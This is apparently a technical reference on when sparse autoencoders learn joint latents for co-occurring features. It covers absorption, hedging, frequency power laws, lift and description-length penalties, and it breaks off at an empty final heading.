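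With two latents instead of one, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. The absorption threshold predicts this, since feature 1 is present in only 40% of the inputs that contain feature 2.

Merging can also let a dictionary represent a feature that isn't worth its own slot. In a variant of the experiment with 20 features, feature 12 was present whenever feature 5 or 7 was. The tied SAE didn't give feature 12 a latent, but the latents for 5 and 7 each included some of it. They also included a negative amount of each other, probably because they would otherwise add feature 12 twice when both fired.

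To measure hedging in language models, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training. A control copy without the extra latents trains on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of the newly represented features, their decoder directions should move more along the new latents' directions than along random ones.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this movement was by far the largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above zero in the widest SAE tested, which had 65,536 latents. The measure doesn't distinguish slight mixing from a complete merger, since an extra slot would reverse both.

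Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption. A narrow dictionary lacks many valuable features, which favours merging, while a wide one has many specific latents that can absorb general features. Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption therefore leads to more hedging, according to the paper.

### The HiPACE boundary

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a threshold for a whole family of features, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. The family has a shared parent direction $v$ of length one. Each child is the parent plus a detail of its own, $u_i = v + \alpha r_i$, where the details $r_i$ have length one and are orthogonal to the parent and to each other. If $k$ children are active, the activation is

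$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i.$$

They compare two dictionaries under L0. The first has a latent for every child, so it reconstructs the activation exactly and incurs a penalty of $\lambda k$. The second has only the parent latent. It incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ and loses all the details, an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

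With $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the boundary is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With one active child there is no boundary, because both dictionaries use one latent and the parent only adds error.

Zhang and colleagues call the choice of the parent latent "absorption", which is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by the word. A child latent here writes $v + \alpha r_i$, which already includes the parent. In the terms used above, the dictionary of children has absorbed the parent completely, and switching to the parent latent merges the children. Zhang and colleagues note that the two meanings differ and that their theorem doesn't predict the missed words that Chanin and colleagues measure.

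The boundary has no term for slots because the comparison penalizes only error and active latents. For a family of $K$ children, one dictionary has $K$ latents and the other has one, but the comparison ignores the $K-1$ freed slots.

Their value is simple to add. If each child is independently active with probability $p$, the family has $Kp$ active children on average, and at least one child is active on a share $\pi = 1-(1-p)^K$ of inputs. If each freed slot can go to a missing feature with frequency $p_C$, the parent latent gives a lower average loss when

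$$\lambda\,(Kp - \pi) + (K-1)(1-\lambda)\,p_C > \alpha^2 Kp.$$

With eight children, $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$, the parent is the better choice once $\lambda$ is above 0.41, ignoring the freed slots. If those slots go to seven missing features, each present on 5% of inputs, the threshold falls to 0.23. A shortage of slots can therefore matter as much as the sparsity penalty.

Zhang and colleagues report that the boundary was accurate to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings. This is limited support, because the test scores the same two strategies on each sample. It mainly shows that the most common number of active children is a good substitute for the full distribution. Training TopK SAEs is a better test. In 12 of 16 settings, the change in strategy happened within one active latent of the prediction. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent as well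 as latents for the details.

The evidence from language models is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, using an SAE trained on Pythia-160m. Before measuring anything, they predicted that families with a higher estimated boundary would be less likely to share one strongest latent, with a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, and it was also positive when they repeated the test at another point in the same model and in the larger Pythia-410m.

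They traced much of this failure to family size, since a latent shared by chance covers a larger fraction of a small family. They then developed a different measure that compares how closely the decoder directions match the parent and the children. On new families, it gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, both in the predicted direction. Random groups of nouns didn't produce correlations this strong.

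The dictionaries do show this regularity, but it does not directly test the boundary. A TopK SAE has no $\lambda$, and the estimate uses the size of the family instead of the number of active children. A single noun usually names one child, and the theory has no finite boundary for one child.

### Four features and four pairs

In the examples so far, joint latents take some of the slots that single features had. They can also replace the single features entirely, as they did in an SAE in the first toy test of Till's argument.

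The researchers imagined two sets of features, such as colours and shapes, and gave every input one feature from each set. With two features per set, there are four features and four possible pairs. A small network first compressed the inputs to two dimensions, placing the two features of each set in opposite directions. The researchers then trained the SAEs on these two-dimensional activations.

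Most of the SAEs learned directions for the pairs when the two features always had equal strength, and did so even more cleanly when their strengths varied independently.

With two features in each of the two sets, four joint latents can replace four single-feature latents, so the dictionary needs no extra slots. Larger sets would need more. Five colours and three shapes, for example, would take 8 single-feature latents but 15 joint ones. The experiment shows that a sparsity penalty can favour joint latents, but it gives little evidence about the trade-off when slots are limited.

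Commenters raised a more basic objection. One pointed out that nothing in the SAE's training data identifies the directions the researchers regard as the true features, and that a different set of features could have produced the same data. Another observed that when both features always have equal strength, every data point lies on a diagonal between them, so the pairs are the natural description of the data.

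One of the researchers accepted this for the equal-strength data and wrote that the SAE wasn't really learning "composed features" there. The researcher called the result for independent strengths more surprising, but concluded that two sets with one feature active in each were probably not the best way to study the problem.

The L1 penalty is enough to explain the result for the second dataset. With exact reconstruction, the average penalty per unit of $\lambda$ is 1 for the single features and 0.94 for the pairs. When the two strengths are equal, the pairs reduce the penalty by 29%. The commenter instead attributed the result to the dataset's directions of greatest variance, which they said are also diagonal. That can't be right if the strengths are independent and uniform, because the data then fill a square evenly and the variance is the same in every direction.

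An L0 penalty wouldn't have the same effect on the second dataset. Unless the two strengths are equal, an exact reconstruction there needs two active latents whichever dictionary the SAE uses.

The preference for pair latents should also reverse if features often occur alone. A lone feature can be represented by one single-feature latent or by two pair latents, whose total activation is 41% higher. If feature strengths are independent and uniformly distributed, single-feature latents have the lower L1 penalty once more than about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. For this small example, that threshold is one answer to the researchers' question of how sparse a pair has to be before the SAE switches to its parts.

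Till noted in the comments that for the equal-strength data, the best dictionary should have latents pointing exactly along the diagonals, but few of the SAEs came close. Some of the errors therefore came from poor optimisation, and calculating the best dictionary cannot predict those errors.

### Conditions for an optimal dictionary

Assuming an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder, Dorrell's theory identifies dictionaries that small changes could improve. It doesn't give a joint frequency at which two features should share a latent.

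The condition described earlier, that an optimal latent never turns on only while another is active, applies to pairs of latents. Separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" violate it, unless their decoder directions are identical, because every labrador is a dog. Absorption, which narrows "dog" to "dog, but not labrador", and *feature splitting*, which replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed, both satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive.

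Separate orthogonal latents for A and B pass the pairwise test if each feature sometimes occurs alone and both are sometimes absent, whether A is present on 10% or 99% of the tokens with B. Complete absorption could have a much lower loss at 99%, but the test can't detect that because it covers only small changes.

A related condition applies to features that have no latent. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" but not for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction. *Feature Hedging* found this hedging in its hierarchical experiment, and the condition implies it without assuming any particular frequencies.

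Dorrell shows that adding a latent in a spare slot can lower the loss whenever some token has a reconstruction error longer than $\lambda/2$ in the notation used here. (The paper writes the L1 penalty with a factor of two, so its threshold is $\lambda$.) Shrinkage leaves an error of $\lambda/2$ along each active latent. If the latents for A and B are orthogonal and both are active, the total error has length $\lambda/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71\lambda$, which is above $\lambda/2$.

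So even when every feature has its own latent, a spare slot can lower the loss on any token with two active latents, A and B. The new latent would point along A + B. This agrees with the earlier prediction that spare slots go to pairs. With enough spare slots, the dictionary would have one latent for each distinct direction in the data, as the reply to Till's post suggested.

Dorrell also tested the pairwise condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. None of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it on the kind of text used for training. Violations appeared on code and on French and German text, and tended to involve one latent that fired only when another did. The SAE therefore had no strict hierarchies among these latents on text like its training data. Absorption or splitting would produce that result, but so would a language model without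 such hierarchies, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

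## Which conjunctions appear first

The break-even frequency falls as a dictionary gets wider, because the best feature it still lacks is rarer. If we know how often each feature occurs, we can work out how wide the dictionary must be before each pair should get a latent. Unless a source is cited, the derivations and counts below are this report's own and use the base case with an L0 penalty.

### From a threshold to an order

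Rank the features by frequency, and let the $i$-th occur on a share $p_i = c\,i^{-s}$ of tokens. If features are independent, features $i$ and $j$ occur together on a share $c^2 (ij)^{-s}$. Single features enter in order of frequency, so once the dictionary has learned $M$ of them, the best missing one has a frequency of about $c M^{-s}$. A joint latent for $i$ and $j$ then lowers the loss more than that feature if

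$$ij \le M\left(\frac{\lambda c}{1-\lambda}\right)^{1/s}.$$

Only the product of the two ranks matters, so the pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) enter at the same value of $M$. With $s = 1$, $c = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the condition is $ij \le M/45$.

| Pair | Joint frequency | Single features learned first |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 in 50 tokens | 90 |
| (1, 3) | 1 in 75 | 135 |
| (2, 3) | 1 in 150 | 270 |
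| (10, 20) | 1 in 5,000 | 9,000 |

With 16,000 single-feature latents, about 1,060 pairs meet the condition, so joint latents would take up 6% of the slots. With a million single-feature latents, about 113,000 pairs would meet it, and the share would be 10%. The share grows only with the logarithm of $M$, so with these values joint latents would not make up most of any dictionary of practical size.

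The formula assumes that the dictionary has learned the first $M$ features cleanly. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with 25 latents should have learned the 25 most frequent of 50 features. It mixed some of the rarer features into its latents because of hedging, even though the number of active latents was right for those 25. In practice, conjunctions therefore appear in a less clear order than in the table.

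### How steeply frequencies fall

A power law is a common assumption here. Word frequencies in English roughly follow a power law with $s = 1$, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a power law as the default for their synthetic features. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests the assumption more directly by fixing in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on. A power-law allocation preserved the language model's performance more than 10% better than an equal allocation on the paper's measure.

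The slope is harder to establish. The Gemma Scope firing rates discussed earlier give $s = 0.74$ and $s = 0.57$. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found values from 1.00 to 1.20 for three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, with a steeper fall among the rarest latents. (They measured this on 100,000 tokens, which is too few to estimate very low rates.) Keeping $c$ and $\lambda$ the same, the slope changes the predictions a great deal:

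| $s$ | Pair (1, 2) enters after | Joint latents beside 16,000 | Joint latents beside 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 48 | 2,200 (12%) | 226,000 (18%) |
| 1.00 | 90 | 1,060 (6%) | 113,000 (10%) |
| 0.74 | 340 | 215 (1%) | 26,000 (3%) |
| 0.57 | 1,600 | 31 (0.2%) | 4,600 (0.5%) |

When the slope is flatter, the best missing feature isn't much rarer than the features already learned, so it remains the better use of a latent for longer.

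Firing rates are an imperfect guide to feature frequencies, though. Michaud and colleagues note that absorption, tiling, and joint latents could distort them. Absorption lowers the firing rate of a general feature's latent, and tiling divides one feature's occurrences among many latents. Joint latents add entries to the list, but with $s = 1$ and 16,000 features, adding the 1,060 joint latents would change the slope between the 100th and the 10,000th latent only from −1 to about −1.03. They would also make the latents for their parts fire less often, which would shift the slope in the opposite direction. Joint latents alone therefore can't explain why the Gemma Scope slopes are so flat.

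A power law with $s = 1$ can't hold for the most frequent latents either. Peter and Søgaard's smallest SAE has 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token. Under this power law, an average of at most about 10 would be active, even if the most frequent latent were active on every token. The curve must therefore be flatter for the most frequent latents than in the middle, where they fitted the slope.

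This matters because the first pairs to enter are made up of the most frequent features. Suppose 100 features each occur on 20% of tokens. All 4,950 of their pairs would meet the condition at once, when the best missing feature occurs on fewer than 1 in 225 tokens. But they couldn't all produce their savings, for reasons given below.

### How lift moves a pair forward

Real features aren't independent. A pair with lift $\ell$ co-occurs $\ell$ times as often as independence would predict, which divides the number of single features that enter before it by $\ell^{1/s}$. With $s = 1$ and a lift of 5, the pair of features 10 and 20 would enter after 1,800 single features instead of 9,000. With $s = 0.57$, the same lift would reduce the number about 17-fold.

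In the running example, "the" occurs on 5% of tokens and mathematical prose on 2%, which puts them at frequency ranks 4 and 10. If they were independent, they would co-occur on 10 of every 10,000 tokens. They co-occur on 15, so the lift is 1.5. The pair therefore enters the dictionary after 1,200 single features, instead of after 1,800 as it would under independence.

Lift is largest when the rarer feature never appears without the more common one. The pair of features 10 and 20 would then enter the dictionary after only 180 single features, but absorption would already have produced the joint latent without using an extra slot.

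### Why the savings don't add up

The counts above treat the saving from each joint latent as separate from the others. Suppose a dictionary has latents for A, B and C and a joint latent for A with B. On a token with all three features, two latents are active: the joint latent and the latent for C. Adding a joint latent for A with C doesn't reduce that number, since A can be paired with B or with C but not with both. The second joint latent saves $\lambda$ only on tokens with A and C but not B.

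Even this assumes that the encoder can choose between the two pairings. Classical sparse coding can, because it searches for the best code for each input. *Representation Learning* (2012) describes this as "explaining away", in which the search keeps the most suitable dictionary entries and sets the others to zero, even when those also correlate strongly with the input.

An SAE encoder computes each latent from a single weighted sum, not by search. Suppose the token with all three features is encoded using the latent for A with B. Then C's own latent must fire at strength 1 on C alone, on B with C, and on all three together, but must be zero on A with C. No ReLU or JumpReLU latent can do this, because the first three requirements force its weights on A and B to be zero, so it also fires at strength 1 on A with C.

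One workable compromise is for both joint latents to fire at two thirds of their usual strength when all three features are present. This writes slightly too much of A and too little of B and C, which leaves an error of 1/3. If B is present on a share $q$ of the tokens with A and C, the second joint latent saves, on average,

$$\lambda(1-q) - \frac{q}{3}$$

per token with A and C. At $\lambda = 0.1$ this is zero when $q$ is 0.23. For the three most frequent features with $s = 1$, $q$ is 0.1, so the pair (1, 3) is still worthwhile once the dictionary has (1, 2). But it enters after about 240 single features with this encoder, compared with 150 for an ideal encoder and 135 if we ignore the overlap.

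The problem gets worse when tokens have many features. A token with $n$ features contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, but at most $n/2$ of them can be used at once. If every pair had a joint latent, each would be useful on only about one in $n - 1$ of its co-occurrences. In the example with 100 features at 20%, a typical token has 20 features, so the fraction would be about 1 in 19. The counts in the tables are therefore upper limits.

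A larger joint latent also saves less when the dictionary already has a smaller one for some of the same features. Features 1, 2 and 3 occur together on 1 in 750 tokens. Without any smaller joint latents, the dictionary would add one for all three after 675 single features. But by then it already has one for features 1 and 2, which halves the saving and delays the larger latent until 1,350. Counting triples this way adds about 100 joint latents to a dictionary with 16,000 single-feature latents and 27,000 to one with a million, again before allowing for overlaps.

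Adding joint latents also means that the single-feature latents are needed less often. With $s = 1$ and 16,000 features, the formula gives feature 1 a joint latent with each of features 2 to 355. At least one of those features is present on two thirds of the tokens with feature 1, so feature 1's own latent would be needed on only the remaining third. That is still 1 in 15 of all tokens, more than enough to justify the slot, so the dictionary keeps the single-feature latent when features are independent.

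In toy experiments, SAEs learn fewer joint latents than would be optimal, even after accounting for overlaps. Bolik and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 100 latents and an L1 penalty in a setting with ten independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. Each of the 45 pairs occurs on 4% of inputs, and the widest SAE had 90 latents left after giving one to each feature. The latents active for two features together were mostly the same as those active for each feature alone, with an overlap that typically ranged from 0.8 to 1. The overlap would be 0 if every pair had its own joint latent.

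The encoder might explain this result, though rarity can't. A ReLU encoder can handle one pair, or several pairs that share no features, but 45 overlapping pairs would interfere with one another.

The changes were much larger in the experiment with adjectives, which typically turned off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents. Absorption probably isn't the whole explanation, since the rates were broadly similar in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together to reduce absorption.

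Overlap does no harm when a feature's partners never occur together. Topics nearly meet this condition, because a passage is rarely about both topology and gravitation. Joint latents should therefore be most numerous where a common word combines with many different topics.

### The many latents for "the"

The dictionaries that prompted Till's argument, which Bricken and colleagues trained on a one-layer language model, contain such a family. The SAE with 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose. The SAE with 16,384 had several narrower versions, which also favoured different next words:

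| Width | Context in which the latent fires on "the" | Words it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | mathematical prose in general | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| 16,384 | machine learning | dataset, classifier |
| 16,384 | abstract algebra and topology | quotient, subgroup |
| 16,384 | gravitation and field theory | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

Another dictionary in the series had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. This is an example of feature splitting, though the latents don't form a simple tree, because latents at one width can merge as well as split at the next.

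Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. On this view, the language model itself has a feature for "the" in topology, and a narrow dictionary combines it with its neighbours.

If the SAE is instead combining separate features, as Till thinks, a narrow SAE has room only for the most common combination, which is "the" in any mathematical prose. A wider one adds "the" in mathematical prose about topology, then rarer combinations in order of frequency. By the formula above, with $s = 1$, increasing the number of latents from 512 to 16,384 adds combinations about 32 times rarer, so a topic that makes up a thirtieth of mathematical prose could get its own latent for "the". With $s = 0.57$, the added combinations would be only about 7 times rarer.

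The formula fits the latent in the smallest dictionary less well. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, under which the pair in the running example would enter after about 2,100 single features at $\lambda = 0.1$. It would enter by about 520 only if $\lambda$ were 0.35. The frequencies in the example are invented, so this doesn't refute Till. But the latent also fires on words such as "this" and "special" that come before a noun in mathematical text, so it isn't a pure combination of the word and the topic.

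Till adds that a dictionary might have enough combinations to do without a latent for "the" itself. This would be hard to achieve. If the best missing feature occurs on 1 in 80,000 tokens, the dictionary gains from replacing the latent for "the" alone only when the combinations cover all but one in a few thousand occurrences of the word, so their contexts would have to include almost all text.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

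The different next words in the table fit both readings, so they don't establish that the features are finer. In a one-layer model, a latent's direct effect on the next word is a linear function of its decoder direction. If the direction for topology makes "quotient" more likely, the sum of that direction and the one for "the" will too.

The latents for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, are better evidence for the view of Bricken and colleagues. The narrowest dictionary had one such latent and the next had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The digit latent made the model less likely to predict another digit next, which is correct because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The model's predictions therefore depend on a distinction that the single latent did not capture.

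Till proposed a more decisive test, which is to check whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose is the sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose. If it is, that would support his reading, while a substantial remainder would be evidence of the extra component discussed earlier.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) comes close to this test by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. Latents from large SAEs often decomposed into interpretable parts, which resembled the latents of smaller SAEs. This fits Till's account, but Bricken and colleagues also expect neighbouring features to have similar directions. Since a shared part is unsurprising on either view, the comparison depends on how much of the latent remains once that part is removed.

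Till also suggested penalising latents whose decoder directions overlap. If real features are nearly orthogonal, the penalty should lead the SAE to find new features without making reconstruction much worse. A commenter on his post tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, while the number of active latents rose from about 17 to 18.

*MetaSAEs* uses a related penalty. A second SAE with 1,800 latents is trained to rebuild the 20,480 decoder columns of the first, and the more accurately it can rebuild a column, the more that column adds to the loss. Reconstruction became worse in both cases, but this doesn't settle the question, since breaking up joint latents should have that effect even if Till is right.

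Changing the number of active latents is more informative. If the sparsity penalty causes the combinations, they should disappear when the penalty is reduced, whereas finer features should remain. Peng and colleagues describe a case where this can happen, with a parent feature "pet" and children "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the family, the SAE mostly represents "pet". With two, one latent represents "pet" with "dog" and the other "pet" with "cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, the SAE can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, and the general latent returns. Joint latents therefore appear before the separate ones in this case, the reverse of the order derived above.

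The last step depends on the loss. With an L0 penalty instead of a cap, and with fixed strengths, the two joint latents reconstruct everything with one active latent, so separating them would raise the loss by $\lambda$ on every token with a pet. The separate latents would return only if the strengths varied enough, which for independent strengths with standard deviation $\sigma$ requires $\sigma^2 > \lambda$.

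Peng and colleagues saw this pattern in SAEs trained on a text-embedding model. At a width of 512, one latent fired on words starting with "a" and detected at least 88% of the examples for each of four two-letter beginnings, such as "ab" and "ap". At 2,048, the closest match detected only 24% to 39% for three of the four, and separate latents each combined "a" with a particular two-letter beginning. At 131,072, a general latent detected at least 93% for all four.

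The wider SAEs also had more active latents, 128 compared with 32. When the researchers gave the narrow SAEs as many active latents as the widest ones, the dip in the middle disappeared. They conclude that too few active latents may be the main cause of feature splitting.

This is the best evidence so far for Till's view that sparsity causes splitting, but it concerns a hierarchy, since every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a". *Tree SAE* (2026) distinguishes this kind of feature splitting from feature composition, where each part can occur without the other, as in a latent for "red triangle". "The" in mathematical prose is a composition by that definition, so it needs an extra slot and could behave differently.

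*Superposition as Lossy Compression* trained SAEs of increasing width on small networks that solve a few parity problems. The number of features found kept growing with width when the L1 penalty was weak, but levelled off when it was stronger. This seems to be evidence against the penalty causing the splitting, since a stronger penalty should then have produced more of it. But these SAEs have tied weights, which make joint latents hard to form whatever the penalty, so the growth probably has another cause.

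A third reading is that one feature has several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that an SAE must split such a feature across many latents if it has to reconstruct it accurately with fewer active latents than the feature has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues mention that latents for a word in a context might belong to a two-dimensional family, with one dimension for the word and one for the context. Allowing more active latents should reduce splitting under this reading too, so that test can't distinguish it from Till's. Changing the word while keeping the topic fixed, and then changing the topic while keeping the word fixed, could distinguish them, because under Till's reading each change should add the same direction whatever the other part is.

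## Frequent together or associated: two ways to count

Under an L0 or L1 penalty, a joint latent saves the same amount each time A and B co-occur, whether the two features are connected or both are just common. Since $p_{AB} = \ell\,p_A\,p_B$, where $\ell$ is the lift, a pair can reach the break-even frequency because its features are strongly associated or because both are common. If the penalty instead counts the bits needed to encode the latents, a joint latent saves nothing on chance co-occurrences. The calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is cited.

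### A chance pair and an associated pair

If features A and B are independent and each is present on 100,000 of a million tokens, they co-occur on 10,000 and their lift is 1. If two other features are each present on only 200 of those tokens but co-occur on 100, they co-occur 2,500 times as often as chance would predict.

At $\lambda = 0.1$ under L0, a joint latent lowers the total loss by 1,000 for the chance pair and by 10 for the associated pair. If the best missing feature occurs on 50 tokens, a latent for it would lower the loss by 45, so the chance pair gets a latent and the associated pair doesn't. Under L1, the reductions for both pairs are about 0.59 times as large, so their order is unchanged.

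The associated pair can't get a joint latent through absorption or merging either. A is present on only half the tokens with B, and absorption requires 83%. Merging the two latents would save 10 and free a slot worth 45, but it would add an error of 100 on the tokens with only one of the features.

If A and B were perfectly associated, meaning that they never occurred apart and always had the same strengths, one latent could represent both without error, however rare they were. Nothing in the activations would then distinguish the pair from a single feature.

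### A price in bits

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats an SAE as a way of sending model activations to someone else. The sender transmits the decoder once and the latent activations for each token, and the receiver uses the decoder to turn the latent activations back into model activations. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best SAE is the one that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy.

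Their simplest formula is an upper bound on the bits per token:

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Here $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $D$ is the width of the dictionary, and $B$ is the number of bits for one activation strength. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits per token, or 21.6 per active latent.

Like L0, this bound doesn't distinguish chance co-occurrences from those due to association, because a joint latent saves 21.6 bits on each one. Unlike L0, it increases slightly with width, since an extra latent makes every index slightly longer. At these settings, a joint latent lowers the bound if its features co-occur on more than about 1 token in 5,800, whatever their lift.

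A better code gives common latents short names and rare ones long names. An active latent with frequency $p$ then costs about $-\log_2 p$ bits. On a co-occurrence, the separate latents cost $-\log_2 p_A - \log_2 p_B$ and the joint latent costs $-\log_2 p_{AB}$, so the joint latent saves

$$\log_2 \frac{p_{AB}}{p_A\,p_B} = \log_2 \ell.$$

For independent features the saving is zero. The joint latent's name is exactly as long as the two names it replaces.

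This formula leaves out two effects. Silent latents also take some bits, and once a joint latent takes over the co-occurrences, the latents for A alone and B alone fire less often, so each firing costs more. Ayonrinde and colleagues include both effects by using the full entropy of each latent,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

They compare $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ for two separate latents with $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$ for three latents that never fire together. The three latents always have the lower L0, but they need fewer bits only when the correlation between A and B is high enough. (For on/off features, this correlation is also called φ.)

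When both features are rare and co-occur on a small fraction of their tokens, a joint latent saves about $\log_2\ell - 1.44$ bits per co-occurrence, where $\ell$ is the lift, so it shortens the description only if the lift exceeds $e \approx 2.7$. The table shows the savings per million tokens, with negative numbers where the joint latent makes the description longer.

| Pair | Lift | L0 saving, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Bits saved, by $\log_2\ell$ | Bits saved, by full entropies |
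|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance pair | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | −15,700 |
| "The" in mathematical prose | 1.5 | 150 | 880 | −1,300 |
| Associated pair | 2,500 | 10 | 1,130 | 1,070 |

The two ways of counting rank the pairs in opposite orders. The running example's lift is so low that Till's joint latent would make the description longer under the full entropies.

Part of that correction comes from coding each latent separately, which ignores that the three latents never fire together. A code that used this fact would save the mutual information between A and B, which is zero for independent features and about 170 bits per million tokens for the running example.

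All these figures also assume that the features' strengths are fixed. If the strengths vary in fixed proportion to each other, a joint latent requires sending one strength instead of two, which saves another 7 bits per co-occurrence in the GPT-2 example. But strengths that vary together are a form of association. If they vary independently, the joint latent adds the reconstruction error calculated earlier.

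### Paying for the decoder column

A new latent also needs a decoder column, which the sender transmits once. Over $T$ tokens, a joint latent shortens the whole message if

$$T\,p_{AB}\,\log_2\ell > \text{bits for the column}.$$

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so at 7 bits per dimension a dictionary column takes 5,376 bits. A latent for the associated pair saves that many bits after about 480 co-occurrences, or 4.8 million tokens, but a latent for the chance pair never saves enough to offset its column.

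A pure joint latent could take far fewer bits to describe, because its column is the sum of two that the receiver already has. Naming two columns out of 25,000 takes 29 bits, and the associated pair would save that many in three co-occurrences. A pair with an extra component of its own would still need a full column.

This rule doesn't involve a missing feature, because the sender can add every worthwhile column. If the number of slots is fixed, the joint latent must also do better than the best alternative use of its slot, as before.

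Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of their calculations because its size doesn't grow with the amount of data. That's reasonable for a dictionary of fixed width, but not for the extreme case they use to show that an SAE can be too sparse. In that case, every possible sequence of 128 tokens has its own latent, and only one latent is active at a time. They calculate that this SAE needs 13,993 bits per token, but they get that figure by multiplying the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the index. Their formula adds the two, which gives 2,006.

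The SAE's 1,405 bits are still fewer. But a dictionary needs entries only for activations that occur, and an index into a billion entries takes only 30 bits. The decoder rules this dictionary out because it takes 5,376 bits for every token in the data.

### Choosing a width by description length

To choose a width, Ayonrinde and colleagues fix an acceptable reconstruction error and train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it. They then round each SAE's activations as coarsely as they can without exceeding that error, and keep the SAE whose activations have the lowest total entropy. They tried this with BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images.

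Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits. Wide SAEs with few active latents learned something close to whole digits, and so did little more than memorise examples. The shortest description came from an SAE in between, whose latents were pen strokes that several digits share. A whole digit is a conjunction of strokes, so minimising description length here favoured the parts over the larger combinations. The researchers also noticed that dead latents became more common around the width where descriptions began to lengthen, though they didn't test this systematically.

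This method only chooses among trained SAEs. Training still limits the number of active latents in the usual way, so an SAE can still learn joint latents for features that co-occur only by chance. Choosing the width afterwards can only rule out SAEs with too many of these latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding entropy to the training loss.

Penalizing latents by the number of bits needed to encode them would not prevent absorption either. Suppose "animal" is present on 10% of tokens and "bird" on 1%, always with "animal", so the lift is 10. Separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take 0.550 bits per token. Latents for "bird" and "animal but not bird" take 0.517, so absorption shortens the description. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that a tree, which encodes whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is, is always shorter still. Here it takes 0.516 bits, only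 slightly less, but it keeps a general latent for "animal".

### Barlow's suspicious coincidences

The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a similar rule for the brain decades earlier. *Horace Barlow* (2021), an obituary, dates his idea of a "suspicious coincidence" to 1985. In his chapter of *Large-Scale Neuronal Theories of the Brain* (1994), edited by Koch and Davis, he argues that the brain should give single elements to such coincidences, meaning conjunctions that occur often but would be rare by chance. His example is edges in natural images, and measurements by his colleague Tolhurst confirmed that they fit this description.

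Barlow's rule requires a pair of features to occur together often, and more often than chance predicts. This excludes pairs that co-occur only as often as chance predicts, as well as pairs that co-occur once in a billion tokens. The product $p_{AB}\log_2\ell$ combines frequency and lift, so it is closer to his principle than lift alone.

Edelman, Hiles and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic principles in unsupervised learning of visual structure* that a third quantity, how well each part predicts the other, also matters. They showed pairs of Chinese characters to 14 people who couldn't read Chinese. In some pairs the characters always appeared together, while in others each character predicted the other only half the time. Both kinds of pair had the same lift.

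After this exposure, people were faster at finding a pair within a larger picture, and they improved much more on the pairs that always appeared together. A second experiment with 81 people varied lift as well. Both quantities had an effect, but they interacted in a way that Edelman and colleagues couldn't explain.

These results are about people, but the distinction also applies to dictionaries. The conditional probabilities $P(A \mid B)$ and $P(B \mid A)$ determine whether absorbing or merging lowers the loss. Two pairs with the same lift can differ greatly in both probabilities.

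In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001), Barlow concluded that he had put too much emphasis on compression and economical codes, partly because the cortex has far more neurons than the optic nerve has fibres. He still thought that the brain needs to know which things occur together, and he gives two arguments that favour different ways of counting co-occurrences.

The first favours separate elements. If the elements are independent, the frequency of any combination is the product of their individual frequencies, so an extra element for a pair that co-occurs only by chance would add no information.

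The second favours giving conjunctions their own elements. To learn what follows an event, an animal has to count how often the event occurs, and the count is unreliable if every element that responds to the event also responds to other events. In the simpler of two models that Barlow describes, accurate counts of $R$ events need about $R$ elements, although $\log_2 R$ would be enough to tell the events apart. For 1,000 events, that is about 1,000 elements instead of 10. It might therefore be worth giving an important conjunction its own element even if its parts were independent.

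### Do chance co-occurrences produce joint latents?

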